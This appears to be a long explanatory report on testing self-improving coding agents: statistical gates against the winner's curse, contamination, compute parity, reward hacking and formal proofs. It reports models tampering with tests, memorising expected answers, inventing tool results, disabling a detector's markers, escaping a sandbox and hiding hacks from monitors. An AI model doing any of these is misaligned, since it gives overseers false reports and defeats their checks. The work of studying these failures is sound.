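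In their model of one round, a candidate's measured gain is its true gain plus two errors. The first, c, is common to all candidates, because the loop compares them with the same current instruction on the same items. The second is each candidate's own. If the true gains have standard deviation s and the candidates' own errors have standard deviation e, the measured gain of the best-scoring candidate overstates its true gain, on average, by

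(1 − h²) × σ × κ + E[c],

where σ = √(s² + e²) and h² = s²/σ².

Here σ is the spread of the measured gains after removing the common error, and 1 − h² is the fraction of their variance that comes from noise. κ is the expected maximum of K draws from a standard normal distribution, which is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. E[c] is the average common error, which is zero on a fresh selection set.

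Suppose s is 7 points, and e is also 7 points with 16 selection items. Half of the variance is then noise and σ is 9.9 points, so the overstatement is 0.5 × 9.9 × 1.03, or about 5 points. With 256 items, e falls to 1.75 points and the overstatement to 0.4 points.

Greedy acceptance adds to this when most proposals are bad. If a candidate is truly 5 points worse than the current version and the difference is measured with a standard error of 5 points, the candidate will still score higher about 16% of the time. In those cases the measured difference is on average 7.6 points too high, so the loop records an average gain of 2.6 points when performance actually fell by 5. Bad proposals were common in Hu and Tang's experiments, where only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction were improvements.

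Hu and Tang then ran a larger study, with hypotheses fixed in advance and eight runs for each combination of model, task and rule. With 16 selection items, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on the selection set than on held-out items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On one task, sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories, the average reported gain from greedy loops with 16 items was 12.5 points, while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

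None of the stricter gates that Hu and Tang tried beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 items, a gate calibrated on pilot data finished 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average, and a gate that chose a candidate on half of the items and confirmed it on the other half finished 1.6 points below. Neither difference was statistically significant. McNemar's test was so strict that it accepted only two changes in eight runs of the smallest model on a question-sorting task, compared with 22 under greedy acceptance, and missed more than half of the held-out gain.

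Hu and Tang suggest that greedy acceptance may be stricter than it looks when a loop reuses its selection set, because a new instruction has to beat the current one's already inflated score. Their results fit this explanation but don't rule out others.

Correcting the reported gain was more successful. After the loop has run, one can score the first and the current instruction on 64 items that the loop never used for selection. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a loop with 16 items uses to score candidates. The audit removed the average exaggeration and reduced the typical error of the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. But the average true gain in those runs was only 6.2 points, so an audit of 64 items can correct the average reported gain across many runs but often can't show whether a particular run achieved anything.

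These loops rewrote instructions for classifying short texts and doing school arithmetic, and none of them wrote code. The largest model had 27 billion parameters. The curse should still appear in coding loops, because the formula requires only noisy scores and a rule that picks the highest, but its size should differ. Coding agents vary more from one attempt to the next, which would make the curse worse under Hu and Tang's model, but coding loops often use 50 to 200 tasks instead of 16, which makes it milder.

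As expected, the Darwin machine's gain on Polyglot was smaller on the tasks that the search hadn't used. Luck may not explain the whole difference, since some of the agent's new features may have suited the 50 tasks it had used better than others.

### Gates with a guarantee

Several recent proposals replace the rule of keeping any change that raises the score with one that limits the chance of adopting a useless change. They differ mainly in whether the limit covers one decision or a whole run, and whether they allow tasks to be reused.

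#### One candidate at a time

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) treats the paired comparison as a series of bets. The gate starts with a wealth of 1 and runs the current version and the candidate on one task after another. It multiplies its wealth by 1.5 if only the candidate passes and by 0.5 if only the current version passes. If both pass or both fail, the wealth stays the same. The gate adopts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20 and rejects it if the tasks run out first.

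When the candidate is no better than the current version, each bet is fair at best, so the expected wealth never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 5%. This limit holds however often the gate checks, so the gate can stop early when a candidate is clearly better. The earlier example, with 30 wins and 18 losses, would end with a wealth of about 0.73. The gate would reject that version unless enough of its wins came early.

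ZayxShawn tested the gate on small Qwen models that rewrote their prompts, using 40 problems to decide whether to accept each change and 120 fresh ones to audit those decisions. In one setting where the loop had no large improvement to find, greedy acceptance still adopted 13 to 21 changes per run, and 72% to 100% of them were useless or harmful according to the audit. PACE adopted fewer than one per run.

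The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so a loop that tries 80 useless candidates could still adopt up to four on average. Hu and Tang point out that the limit no longer holds if the loop first picks the best of several candidates by their results on the same tasks, or reuses those tasks in later rounds.

#### A whole run with fresh data

In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe a system that limits the probability that a run ever adopts a change that isn't an improvement. Like the Darwin machine, it doesn't require a proof, as Schmidhuber's did, but it does require more than a higher score. It searches freely on development data, then freezes one candidate. After that, it compares the candidate with the current version on newly drawn data, using a valid statistical test such as the exact sign test.

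The k-th such comparison must reach the significance level

αₖ = δ / (k(k + 1)).

These levels add up to at most δ however long the run lasts. If δ is 5%, the level is 2.5% for the first candidate, 0.83% for the second and 0.045% for the tenth. The rise from 100 to 112 solved tasks, with its probability of about 6%, would fail even the first test.

In a demonstration with an image classifier, each comparison used 25,000 random draws from a fixed pool of images. The first candidate was right on 3,941 draws that the current model got wrong and wrong on 954 that the current model got right, so the gate accepted it. The second candidate had improved by 0.43 points on the development data, but it had 401 wins and 405 losses on the new draws, so the gate rejected it.

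Tests this strict miss real improvements. Wu and colleagues calculate that one of their tests, limited to 512 observations, would detect a particular modest gain 29% of the time at a 5% significance level, but only 5% of the time at the stricter level used for the tenth comparison. At that stricter level, no test with the same data could detect the gain more than 15% of the time. The guarantee also depends on keeping the evaluator, the confirmation data and the record of past tests out of the system's reach, which is a real constraint for an agent that edits its own code.

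#### A whole run on one benchmark

Coding loops lack fresh data, since SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks and good new ones take work to build. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gate called REUSE that keeps its guarantee when every round uses the same evaluation set.

Reusing the same tasks is a problem because the loop designs later candidates using earlier results on them. REUSE hides the scores and tells the loop only which candidate, if any, it adopted. The evaluation set can then influence the search only through the history of these decisions, and the possible histories can be counted. For example, if there is one candidate per round and one adoption in the first nine rounds, there are nine possible histories, one for each round in which the adoption could have happened. REUSE keeps its tests valid under every possible history.

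If p adoptions came before round t and each round has K candidates, each candidate must meet an error limit of

α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹],

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose p earlier rounds. With α at 5%, one candidate per round and one earlier adoption, the limit in round 10 is about 8 in a million.

Sun and colleagues also give a formula for the smallest improvement that the gate can reliably detect. If the two versions get different results on 24% of tasks, as in the earlier example, the minimum in round 10 is roughly 17 points with 200 tasks, 11 points with 500 and 5 or 6 points with 2,000. On a benchmark the size of SWE-bench Verified, the gains from most single edits to a scaffold would probably be too small to pass.

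Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a program that predicts forest types from map data. A Qwen model proposed up to eight changes per round for 200 rounds, and the researchers ran every gate 30 times. With 2,000 evaluation items, greedy acceptance made 75 false promotions, nearly a fifth of its total, while REUSE made none. But the final programs improved by almost the same amount, 7.04 points with greedy acceptance and 7.02 with REUSE. As in Hu and Tang's study, the stricter gate gave a more trustworthy record of which changes had helped but didn't produce a better system.

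Today's coding loops don't meet REUSE's conditions. SICA and the Darwin machine read the logs of benchmark tasks they failed, which reveal far more than a yes-or-no answer. To meet the conditions, they would have to take their logs from separate development tasks.

#### Reporting after the search

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, correct the reported score without changing the search. Their method, SIREN, freezes a shortlist of candidates once the search is over. It then splits a separate pool of tasks in half at random, uses one half to weight the candidates, and scores the weighted shortlist on the other half. It averages the results over ten such splits. Its confidence interval accounts for uncertainty in the choice of candidates as well as in their scores, and becomes accurate as the pool grows.

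The guarantee covers the frozen shortlist and the weighting rule, but not the shortlist's best member or the search that produced the shortlist. The main experiments weighted candidates very evenly. Under SIREN's formula, two candidates scoring 60% and 50% would get weights of 52% and 48%. On sets of maths and law questions, the best candidate's score on the same pool was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, while SIREN was within 0.2 points. That reference is the expected result of SIREN's own rule, so part of the difference comes from comparing the best candidate with something close to an average one. Someone who plans to use only the best version needs a rule that puts nearly all the weight on it, or a separate test of that version alone.

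### When the model has seen the tasks

None of these methods detects contamination, which occurs when test tasks or their solutions were in the model's training data. Adding more tasks doesn't help either, because the error isn't random. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found signs of contamination.

The effect of contamination on a comparison depends on what changed between the versions. If only the scaffold changed, both versions use the same model, which has memorized the same solutions. Contamination then inflates both scores but affects the difference between them less, although the new scaffold may be better at eliciting memorized solutions. If the weights changed, the new version may have been trained on tasks or code that weren't in the old version's training data, and the whole gain could come from memorization.

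Tasks with different identifiers can still have the same content. Hu and Tang found that 12 questions in their held-out set also appeared word for word, under different identifiers, among the items available to the loop. No run had more than two of them in its selection or feedback items, and removing all 12 didn't change the main conclusions. Coding tasks can also overlap without sharing any text, for example if they concern neighbouring functions in the same project. Nearly half of SWE-bench Verified comes from Django, so a random split would put many closely related tasks on both sides. It is safer to hold out entire projects and to use fixes that developers wrote after the model's training data ended.

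### Equal computation

A new version may also score higher simply because it does more work per task, as the Darwin machine's best agent does.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared scaffold rewriting with plain repetition on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks. Each method had a budget of five attempts per task. Repeated sampling spent it on five independent attempts with the original scaffold. Scaffold evolution spent it on five rounds, each with a scaffold revised in the light of earlier results. These are the averages for three models when both methods could see the test results:

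| | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Original scaffold, one attempt | 67.6% |
| Evolved scaffold, one attempt | 69.7% |
| Evolved scaffolds, any of five rounds | 79.0% |
| Original scaffold, any of five attempts | 82.0% |

A single attempt with the evolved scaffold scored only 2.1 points higher than a single attempt with the original, a difference that could well be noise on 89 tasks. Most of the apparent progress came from making five attempts. Without access to test results, the evolved scaffold scored 67.4%, slightly below the original's 68.2%, while five attempts from which the model picked one reached 72.3%.

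One argument for scaffold evolution is that it uses compute only once, and the better scaffold could then help with thousands of new tasks. Repeated sampling takes five times as much compute on every task, and without tests the user can't be sure which attempt is right. Trying the evolved scaffold on new tasks would settle this, and Wang and colleagues report only limited generalisation there.

The Terminal-Bench test covered a single evolution method, with one component disabled, for only five rounds. A longer search might do better. In *Evo-Bench* (2026), the scaffolds that two models developed kept improving as the search budget grew from 24 to 48 hours. Wang and colleagues also found that scaffold rewriting beat repeated refinement with a fixed scaffold by 80% on the long puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3. The failure on Terminal-Bench therefore doesn't rule out gains from evolved scaffolds,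 but it shows why the old version needs the same budget when the two are compared.

### A protocol for "solves more coding tasks"

The following procedure would test claim 2 for one old version and one new version:

1. **Reserve the tasks before the search starts.** If the versions get different results on 24% of tasks, about 600 tasks give an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 5 points with a one-sided test at the 5% level. About 150 are enough for a gain of 10 points. Take them from projects that the search doesn't use and from fixes newer than both versions' training data, and check their tests for faults.
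2. **Keep the reserved tasks and the grading code out of the loop's reach.** The loop can choose its winner in any way it likes on other tasks.
3. **Freeze everything.** Fix the two versions, the limits on money and time per task, the number of attempts and the statistical test before either version sees a reserved task.
4. **Give both versions the same budget.** If the new version makes three attempts and picks one, also test the old version with three attempts and the same way of picking.
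5. **Run both on every task in fresh environments.** If there is money for repeated runs, average the results for each task first. Three runs on 600 tasks reduce the noise from the model's randomness, but there are still only 600 tasks.
6. **Compare task by task.** Report the gain and its confidence interval, whatever the result.
7. **Don't reuse the reserved tasks for free.** If the new version fails and the developers return with another, they need new tasks or a stricter threshold that allows for the earlier attempt.

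Suppose the test has 600 tasks, and the new version gains 90 and loses 54. The proportions are the same as in the 200-task example, so the rise is again 6 points, but the one-sided probability is about 0.002 instead of 0.06, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 10 points. That would be good evidence that the new version passes more tasks of this kind on the same budget, and it would verify claim 2 if the passes came from solving the tasks.

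## Passing the tests without doing the task

The Django patches that failed on numeric passwords look like honest attempts, and they passed because the tests missed a case. A model can also get a false pass by reward hacking. It may write a program that works on the inputs in the tests it can see and few others. It may also alter the check, for example by weakening a test, or look up the published fix.

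Accidental false passes depend mostly on the tests. Reward hacking can become more common during training even if the tests never change.

### How training spreads a shortcut

Training on test results makes whatever passes more likely, and a pass carries no record of how the program got it. Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 1% of its attempts at some hard tasks, and the shortcut always passes. The other 99% are honest attempts, of which one in five is correct and passes. Shortcuts then make up nearly 5% of the passing programs. If the next version imitates those programs, it will take the shortcut in about 5% of its attempts, and so on:

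| Round | Attempts that take the shortcut | Pass rate | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 21% | 20% |
| 1 | 5% | 24% | 19% |
| 2 | 20% | 36% | 16% |
| 3 | 56% | 65% | 9% |
| 4 | 86% | 89% | 3% |

The score more than quadruples while correct programs almost disappear. On easier tasks, where 80% of genuine attempts pass, the shortcut has much less of an advantage and would still make up only about 2% of attempts after four rounds.

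The example is crude because the model never gets better at honest work, but an experiment with real models had a similar result. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on hard contest problems. They based the reward on an ordinary test runner with known weaknesses, and graded the same programs with a stricter checker that wasn't used in training. When the prompt described the weaknesses, all four models passed the ordinary runner more and more often, while their pass rates on the strict checker stayed near zero. Prompts that forbade exploiting the weaknesses delayed and reduced the hacking but didn't prevent it. Hacking also emerged when the weaknesses were described only in documents from earlier training and not in the prompt.

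Either way, the researchers had given the model knowledge of the shortcut. The experiment is good evidence that training amplifies a shortcut the model knows about, but it provides little evidence of how often a model would discover one on its own.

### A monitor that changes during training

*The Verification Horizon* judges verifiers by three criteria:

- **Scalability:** whether the verifier is cheap enough to run at the scale of training.
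- **Faithfulness:** how much of the user's real intent its judgements reflect.
- **Robustness:** whether those judgements hold up on unusual inputs and against a model that training pushes to exploit them.

The Qwen Team argues that most existing verifiers meet only two of three requirements: scalability, faithfulness and robustness. Unit tests fall short on faithfulness. Human experts are faithful and robust, but there aren't enough of them to grade millions of attempts. Language-model judges are cheap to run and can assess more of the task's intent, but a model in training learns to produce whatever they score highly. When the team had a judge grade web pages from screenshots and source code, the models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code.

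To block known shortcuts in repository tasks, the team deleted the parts of each project's history that might contain the fix and cut off network access where a task didn't need it. It then reviewed the model Qwen-Turbo's attempts at its training tasks. Overall, 60% of attempts passed. When the model tampered with the tests or the grading software, or fitted its code to the visible tests, 41% to 52% of attempts passed. But in the 4.3% of attempts where it retrieved an existing solution, the pass rate was 72%.

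The Qwen Team takes this as a sign that hardening the environment had removed much of the benefit of tampering. That may be right, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of tampering from the difficulty of the task. If the model tampers mainly when it is stuck, those attempts would have a low pass rate even if tampering helped.

To deal with the remaining shortcuts, the team added a monitor to the training process. It checks the trajectory, the full record of an attempt, including commands, network connections, opened files and the final patch. Training penalises trajectories that match a known pattern of shortcut-taking. Periodically, an AI reviewer reads a sample of recent trajectories, focusing on those that passed or triggered the monitor, and adds any new kind of shortcut to the known patterns.

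The team then counted two kinds of pass. A "hacked" pass triggers the monitor and a "clean" pass doesn't:

| | Clean, no monitor | Clean, with monitor | Hacked, no monitor | Hacked, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% | 64.98% | 41.35% | 0.70% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% | 66.33% | 23.76% | 0.84% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% | 50.27% | 20.61% | 0.13% |
| Average | 40.22% | 60.53% | 28.57% | 0.56% |

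The ordinary benchmark score includes both clean and hacked passes. That score averaged 68.8% without the monitor and 61.1% with it. The unmonitored model scored higher on all three benchmarks, so a check based only on test results would have kept the wrong model.

The same thing happened over time within the unmonitored run. Late in training, its clean pass rate fell sharply while its ordinary pass rate held up, so the ordinary pass rate alone would not have shown the decline.

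However, the monitor that defines "clean" is the one used in training, so any hack it misses counts as a clean pass. Training against a monitor can reduce flags by making the model stop hacking or by making it hack in ways the monitor doesn't detect, and either change would increase the share of passes counted as clean. The periodic reviews make the second explanation less likely, since the reviewer looks for new shortcuts among the passing attempts, but the reviewer can also miss some. A stronger test would have people, or a detector that training never used, examine a random sample of clean passes from both models.

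### Benchmarks that measure cheating

To measure how often models hack, researchers need tasks where they can tell a hack from a solution. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) made tasks from SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench impossible by changing the tests to contradict the task description or each other. For example, a test might require a function to return 3 when the description says it should return 2. They told the models to follow the description, leave the tests alone and stop if they found a faulty one, so a model could pass only by breaking these instructions.

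GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered expectation and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the contest problems with one altered expectation. Models cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones. Zhong and colleagues suggest that a model has to understand a large codebase even to cheat in it.

Those rates are for models from 2025. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) tested newer models on 20 short Python tasks, each with four sound tests and one that contradicts the task description. Each model attempted every task six times under varying conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 86% of its attempts, Qwen3.7-Plus in 69% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 65%. Threatening the models with shutdown, or telling them that a human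 auditor would review their changes, had no statistically significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons.

Adding one sentence saying that the description takes priority over the tests stopped the cheating. None of the seven models in that experiment cheated in any of its 280 attempts. The original instructions conflicted, because the models were supposed to follow the description but also knew that acceptance required every test to pass. Much of the cheating seems to come from how they resolved this conflict. Their failure to report it is harder to excuse, because the three models that cheated recognised the conflict in their reasoning in 95% of attempts but clearly told the user about it in only 27%.

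Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026), in *EvilGenie*, object that correcting a wrong test may be exactly what a user wants. Most of their own 154 contest problems are solvable. The agent can read and edit most of the tests, while the researchers hold back up to ten for each problem. Gabor and colleagues used the benchmark to compare three ways of detecting hacks:

- **Held-out tests.** Fourteen programs passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven were hacks, three were rough shortcuts that didn't solve the general problem, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed a case. Three other rough shortcuts, all from Claude Sonnet 4, passed every test, including the held-out ones.
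- **File checks.** These mostly caught Gemini 2.5 Pro deleting the test script after its correct solution had passed, apparently to tidy up.
- **Model judges.** On the solvable problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one program and missed no known hack.

The last result is weaker than it looks. The researchers had only 12 positive cases on which to compare the judges. They also mainly read programs that some detector had flagged, so the count probably leaves out hacks that every detector missed.

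Agents running GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro outright hacked only 0.7% to 2.1% of the 145 solvable problems. On nine problems whose tests reject some valid answers, the agents stored the expected answers 22% to 44% of the time. Faulty tests therefore encourage cheating as well as misgrade honest programs. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the hacking rate fell as the models improved, but Gabor and colleagues point out that the hacking may now occur on harder problems than the ones they tested.

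*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the Center for AI Safety, also uses tasks that look possible, and covers ten kinds of work. In its software tasks, cheating means looking for the existing fix. *CheatBench* found no such attempts by Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6 Sol, while Muse Spark 1.3 cheated on 50% of these tasks and Kimi K3 on 53%. Averaged over all ten categories, the nine agents' cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7.

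GPT-6 Sol averaged 72%, despite scoring zero on software. A model can evidently avoid one kind of shortcut and still take others whenever it finds them. Phan and colleagues warn that even a low overall score shows only that an agent didn't take the shortcuts they planted.

### When the score depends on how cheating counts

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's "50% time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. The tasks take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

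In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same scaffold. The estimate came to depend on what to do with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
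| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

None of the three ways to score a cheating attempt is obviously right. The model might have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. If METR had left these attempts out, it would have lost all its data on several of the long tasks that reveal most about a strong model. METR considers none of the resulting figures a robust measurement.

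How cheating is counted can also decide whether a new version appears to have improved. Suppose the old version solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly and never cheats, while the new one solves 45 honestly and cheats on 15 others. The new version's score is 45% if cheating counts as failure and 60% if it counts as success. Excluding the 15 tasks gives 45 of 85, or 53%, which also looks like a gain unless the old version is scored on the same 85. Developers therefore need to choose the scoring rule, the budget and the statistical test before they run the comparison.

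### A perfect score from a broken detector

A loop that rewrites a scaffold can exploit its score without changing any weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine's developers saw this in a side experiment. With very long inputs, the Claude model inside their agents sometimes wrote out a tool command and an invented result as ordinary text. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when it hadn't run any. The developers used the machine to try to evolve an agent that no longer did this.

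Their detector relied on special markers that the agent's code added to the log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. Each new agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks and could score up to 2 points.

In a run of 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 and had actually reduced the problem of invented results. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two rounds of changes to the original agent. It had removed the markers the detector looked for, despite an instruction to leave them alone, so the model could go on inventing results undetected. The edit reads like an ordinary change of log format and may have been just that. Selection by score favours such an edit whatever the reason for it, so a gate would have ranked the agent that broke the detector above the one that had made progress.

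The developers had already hidden the detector's code from the agents that were editing themselves. They report that this kind of hacking happened more often without that precaution. But the agents could still change something the detector depended on.

### How far the defences go

Hiding the tests is meant to keep models from writing programs that only fit the tests they can see. In Zhong and colleagues' study, it cut successful cheating nearly to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only restored ordinary performance and stopped the models from editing the tests, but left other ways to cheat. Hidden tests also aren't always secure. METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol trying to find out what was in a hidden test suite.

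During training, rewards also reveal information about hidden tests. A model that attempts the same task many times can learn what its tests accept without ever seeing them. The final measurement needs tests not used in training, for the same reason that it needs tasks not used in the search.

Isolation protects the grading software and keeps published answers out of reach, but it has to hold against agents that are good at getting around restrictions. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found models trying to search for answers online and to attack the system hosting them. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation reached the public internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation, published that August, concluded that the agents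 seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

Clearer instructions are easy to add and can reduce cheating. On contest problems with contradictory tests, Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop and explain any faulty test. On SWE-bench tasks, letting the model end the attempt and ask for human help cut the rate from 54% to 9%. But these results come from models that had already been trained. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, where training kept rewarding the shortcuts, forbidding them only slowed their spread.

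Monitoring can catch shortcuts that nobody anticipated, but it works best where the code is simple. Zhong and colleagues' model-based monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems, but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks. In one case, an agent justified a wrong program by saying that it preserved compatibility with older code, and the monitor accepted the explanation. If 30% of a model's passes are hacks, a monitor that catches 42% to 65% of them and raises no false alarms would still leave hacks making up 13% to 20% of the remaining passes. Real monitors also raise false alarms. When Hu and colleagues had a separate agent review code, fewer hacks were delivered, but the agent also rejected some genuine solutions.

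Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough to catch its hacks. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the model's reasoning often didn't mention the hack it was using. Phan and colleagues describe a protein-design task in which Claude Opus 5 wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's work, then opened the file in its next command. METR is somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's faults were so easy to see, and says it might worry more about a later model with far fewer of them, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping one monitor out of training and using it only to evaluate the trained model.

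#### Can a fixed reward last?

The Qwen Team concludes that no fixed reward function can remain effective as models grow more capable, so the verifier has to keep changing with the model. One can argue instead that fixed rewards fail because of avoidable loopholes. If an agent can't reach the grading software or the published fix, and the hidden tests are thorough enough, becoming more capable gives it nothing more to exploit. The Qwen Team's data offer some support for this: after hardening, only the attempts that looked for an existing solution passed more often than average. Programming puzzles are a clearer case, because whether a number divides a 60-digit number doesn't depend on how capable the solver is.

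The Qwen Team's argument is more convincing for repository tasks. Some of those tasks need network access, and audits of SWE-bench show that their tests are rarely thorough. A newer model may also find gaps in a verifier that was good enough for earlier models.

But the evidence doesn't fully support the general claim, because it comes from one developer's models and from environments with known loopholes. Hacking also doesn't simply increase with ability. Claude Opus 5.5 is among the strongest current models and had the lowest hacking rate on *CheatBench*. The Decoder reports that the UK institute also found that cheating depends substantially on how developers train a model, "and not just raw capability".

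Changing the verifier also makes model versions harder to compare. If developers grade the new model under stricter rules than the old one, a real gain can look like a loss. They have to run both models through the same verifier, preferably the latest one, and regrade the old model whenever a review finds a new shortcut.

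## What proofs can establish and what no checker can decide

Every check described so far runs a program on a limited number of inputs. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. A function that takes a list of any length has infinitely many. A mathematical proof can cover every input because it is based on the program's code rather than on the results of running it.

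If a training loop accepted only programs proved to meet their specifications, it could no longer accept a program that violates its specification on an input the tests missed. A specification could still be wrong, though, and a proof about one program doesn't show that the model that wrote it has improved.

### Proving that a program sorts

Dafny, Verus and Lean are tools that check proofs about programs. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, Verus checks programs written in part of the Rust language, and Lean is a language for writing both programs and mathematical proofs. A formal specification usually consists of preconditions, which the input must satisfy, and postconditions, which the output must satisfy. In Dafny, a first attempt at specifying a sorting function might be:

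```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
```

The second line is a postcondition. It requires each number in the output b to be no larger than any number after it. As with the random tests of a sorting function, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy this rule, so the specification needs a second postcondition:

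```
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

A multiset records which numbers a list contains and how often each appears, so the output must now be a permutation of the input.

Suppose the program sorts a list by inserting each number in turn into its proper place among those before it. The proof needs a loop invariant, a statement that is true when the loop starts and stays true after every pass. Here the invariant is that after i passes, the first i numbers are in order and the whole list still contains the original numbers. The verifier checks that this holds at the start, that each pass preserves it, and that it implies both postconditions when the loop ends. The proof applies to lists of any length.

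Dafny and Verus leave most of the proof to an automatic solver, and the programmer adds invariants and other hints until the solver succeeds. Lean requires a complete proof, which a small program called the kernel checks step by step. In either case the user has to trust the checker and the compiler, and the guarantee covers only what is in the specification. For example, a sorting program can satisfy both postconditions and still be too slow to use, because neither one limits running time.

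### How often models succeed

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, collected 1,006 programming-contest problems, each with a formal specification, a Rust program and a Verus proof. GPT-5.5 was the best overall of the ten models they tested. Its first-attempt results were:

| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Write the program from the description | 97.5% |
| Write the specification from the description | 57.2% |
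| Write the proof, given the program and specification | 13.8% |
| Do all three from the description | 6.8% |

On a subset of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 could also revise its failed proofs using Verus's error messages. Its success rate was 14.5% after one round of revision and 48.5% after ten.

The proof-writing figures are already out of date. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) reports that agents running Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,007 problems in the version of the benchmark it used. Translating the programs and specifications into Lean produced 1,325 theorems. An agent could submit up to 40 proofs per theorem but never needed more than seven, and Lean accepted the first submission for 71% of theorems. The median cost was $1.20 per proof.

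The researchers work for Asymptotic, the company that developed the verifier. Their agents could also run Lean as often as they liked between submissions and look at other accepted proofs, so the 71% isn't comparable with GPT-5.5's 13.8%. They also reran the benchmark's own Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, which gives a closer comparison. Claude Opus 5.5 proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. The reference proofs had been public since May, so the model might have seen them in training, but there were no Lean versions to memorise. For short programs that already have a specification, writing the proof no longer seems to be the main obstacle.

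Success rates are lower when the model also has to write the program. In *P³* (2026), which used the older Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the three methods solved between 22% and 75% of the tasks in each of three Lean benchmarks.

Models also cheat on proofs. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 77 textbook algorithms. Dafny accepted Gemini 3 Flash's solutions to 56% of them, but a language-model judge approved solutions to only 40%. Some solutions told the verifier to assume a contradiction, from which any conclusion follows. Others proved a simpler algorithm than the one requested. The VeriContest checks block the first trick by forbidding commands that skip a proof. The second trick works because the specification described the right output but not the method.

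### Who checks the specification

For VeriContest, at least two human experts reviewed each problem. Xie and colleagues then turned most of the postconditions into executable programs and ran them on deliberately wrong outputs. Sixty postconditions accepted at least one of them. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number is absent. Its specification accepted −9 and −8 as positions, so a program could have been wrong even with a valid proof that it met the specification.

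Expert review alone had missed those 60 gaps, about 6% of the benchmark. Tests can miss errors too. Zhao and colleagues cite a report of specification errors in 10% of Verina, an earlier Lean benchmark that was checked with tests. They relied mainly on experts instead, and for some of the hardest problems they also confirmed that removing any clause would allow unwanted behaviour, as removing the permutation clause does for sorting.

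Serbanuta and colleagues had to rewrite every specification for their own tool, which could have introduced new errors. They validated 658 of the 1,007 by running them on the benchmark's correct and incorrect outputs. An AI agent reviewed the rest, but it sampled only 40 of the 178 in two groups that the tests couldn't check. The other 138 had neither a full test nor an individual review. The reviews found no errors, and an automatic translator produced most of the specifications, so serious mistakes may well be rare, but proving all the theorems doesn't show that each one states the intended requirement.

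A verifier can also report success when there is almost no specification. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reproduced an existing Dafny pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the pipeline's programs for HumanEval, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. For those programs, Dafny showed little more than that the code was well formed and would finish. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification.

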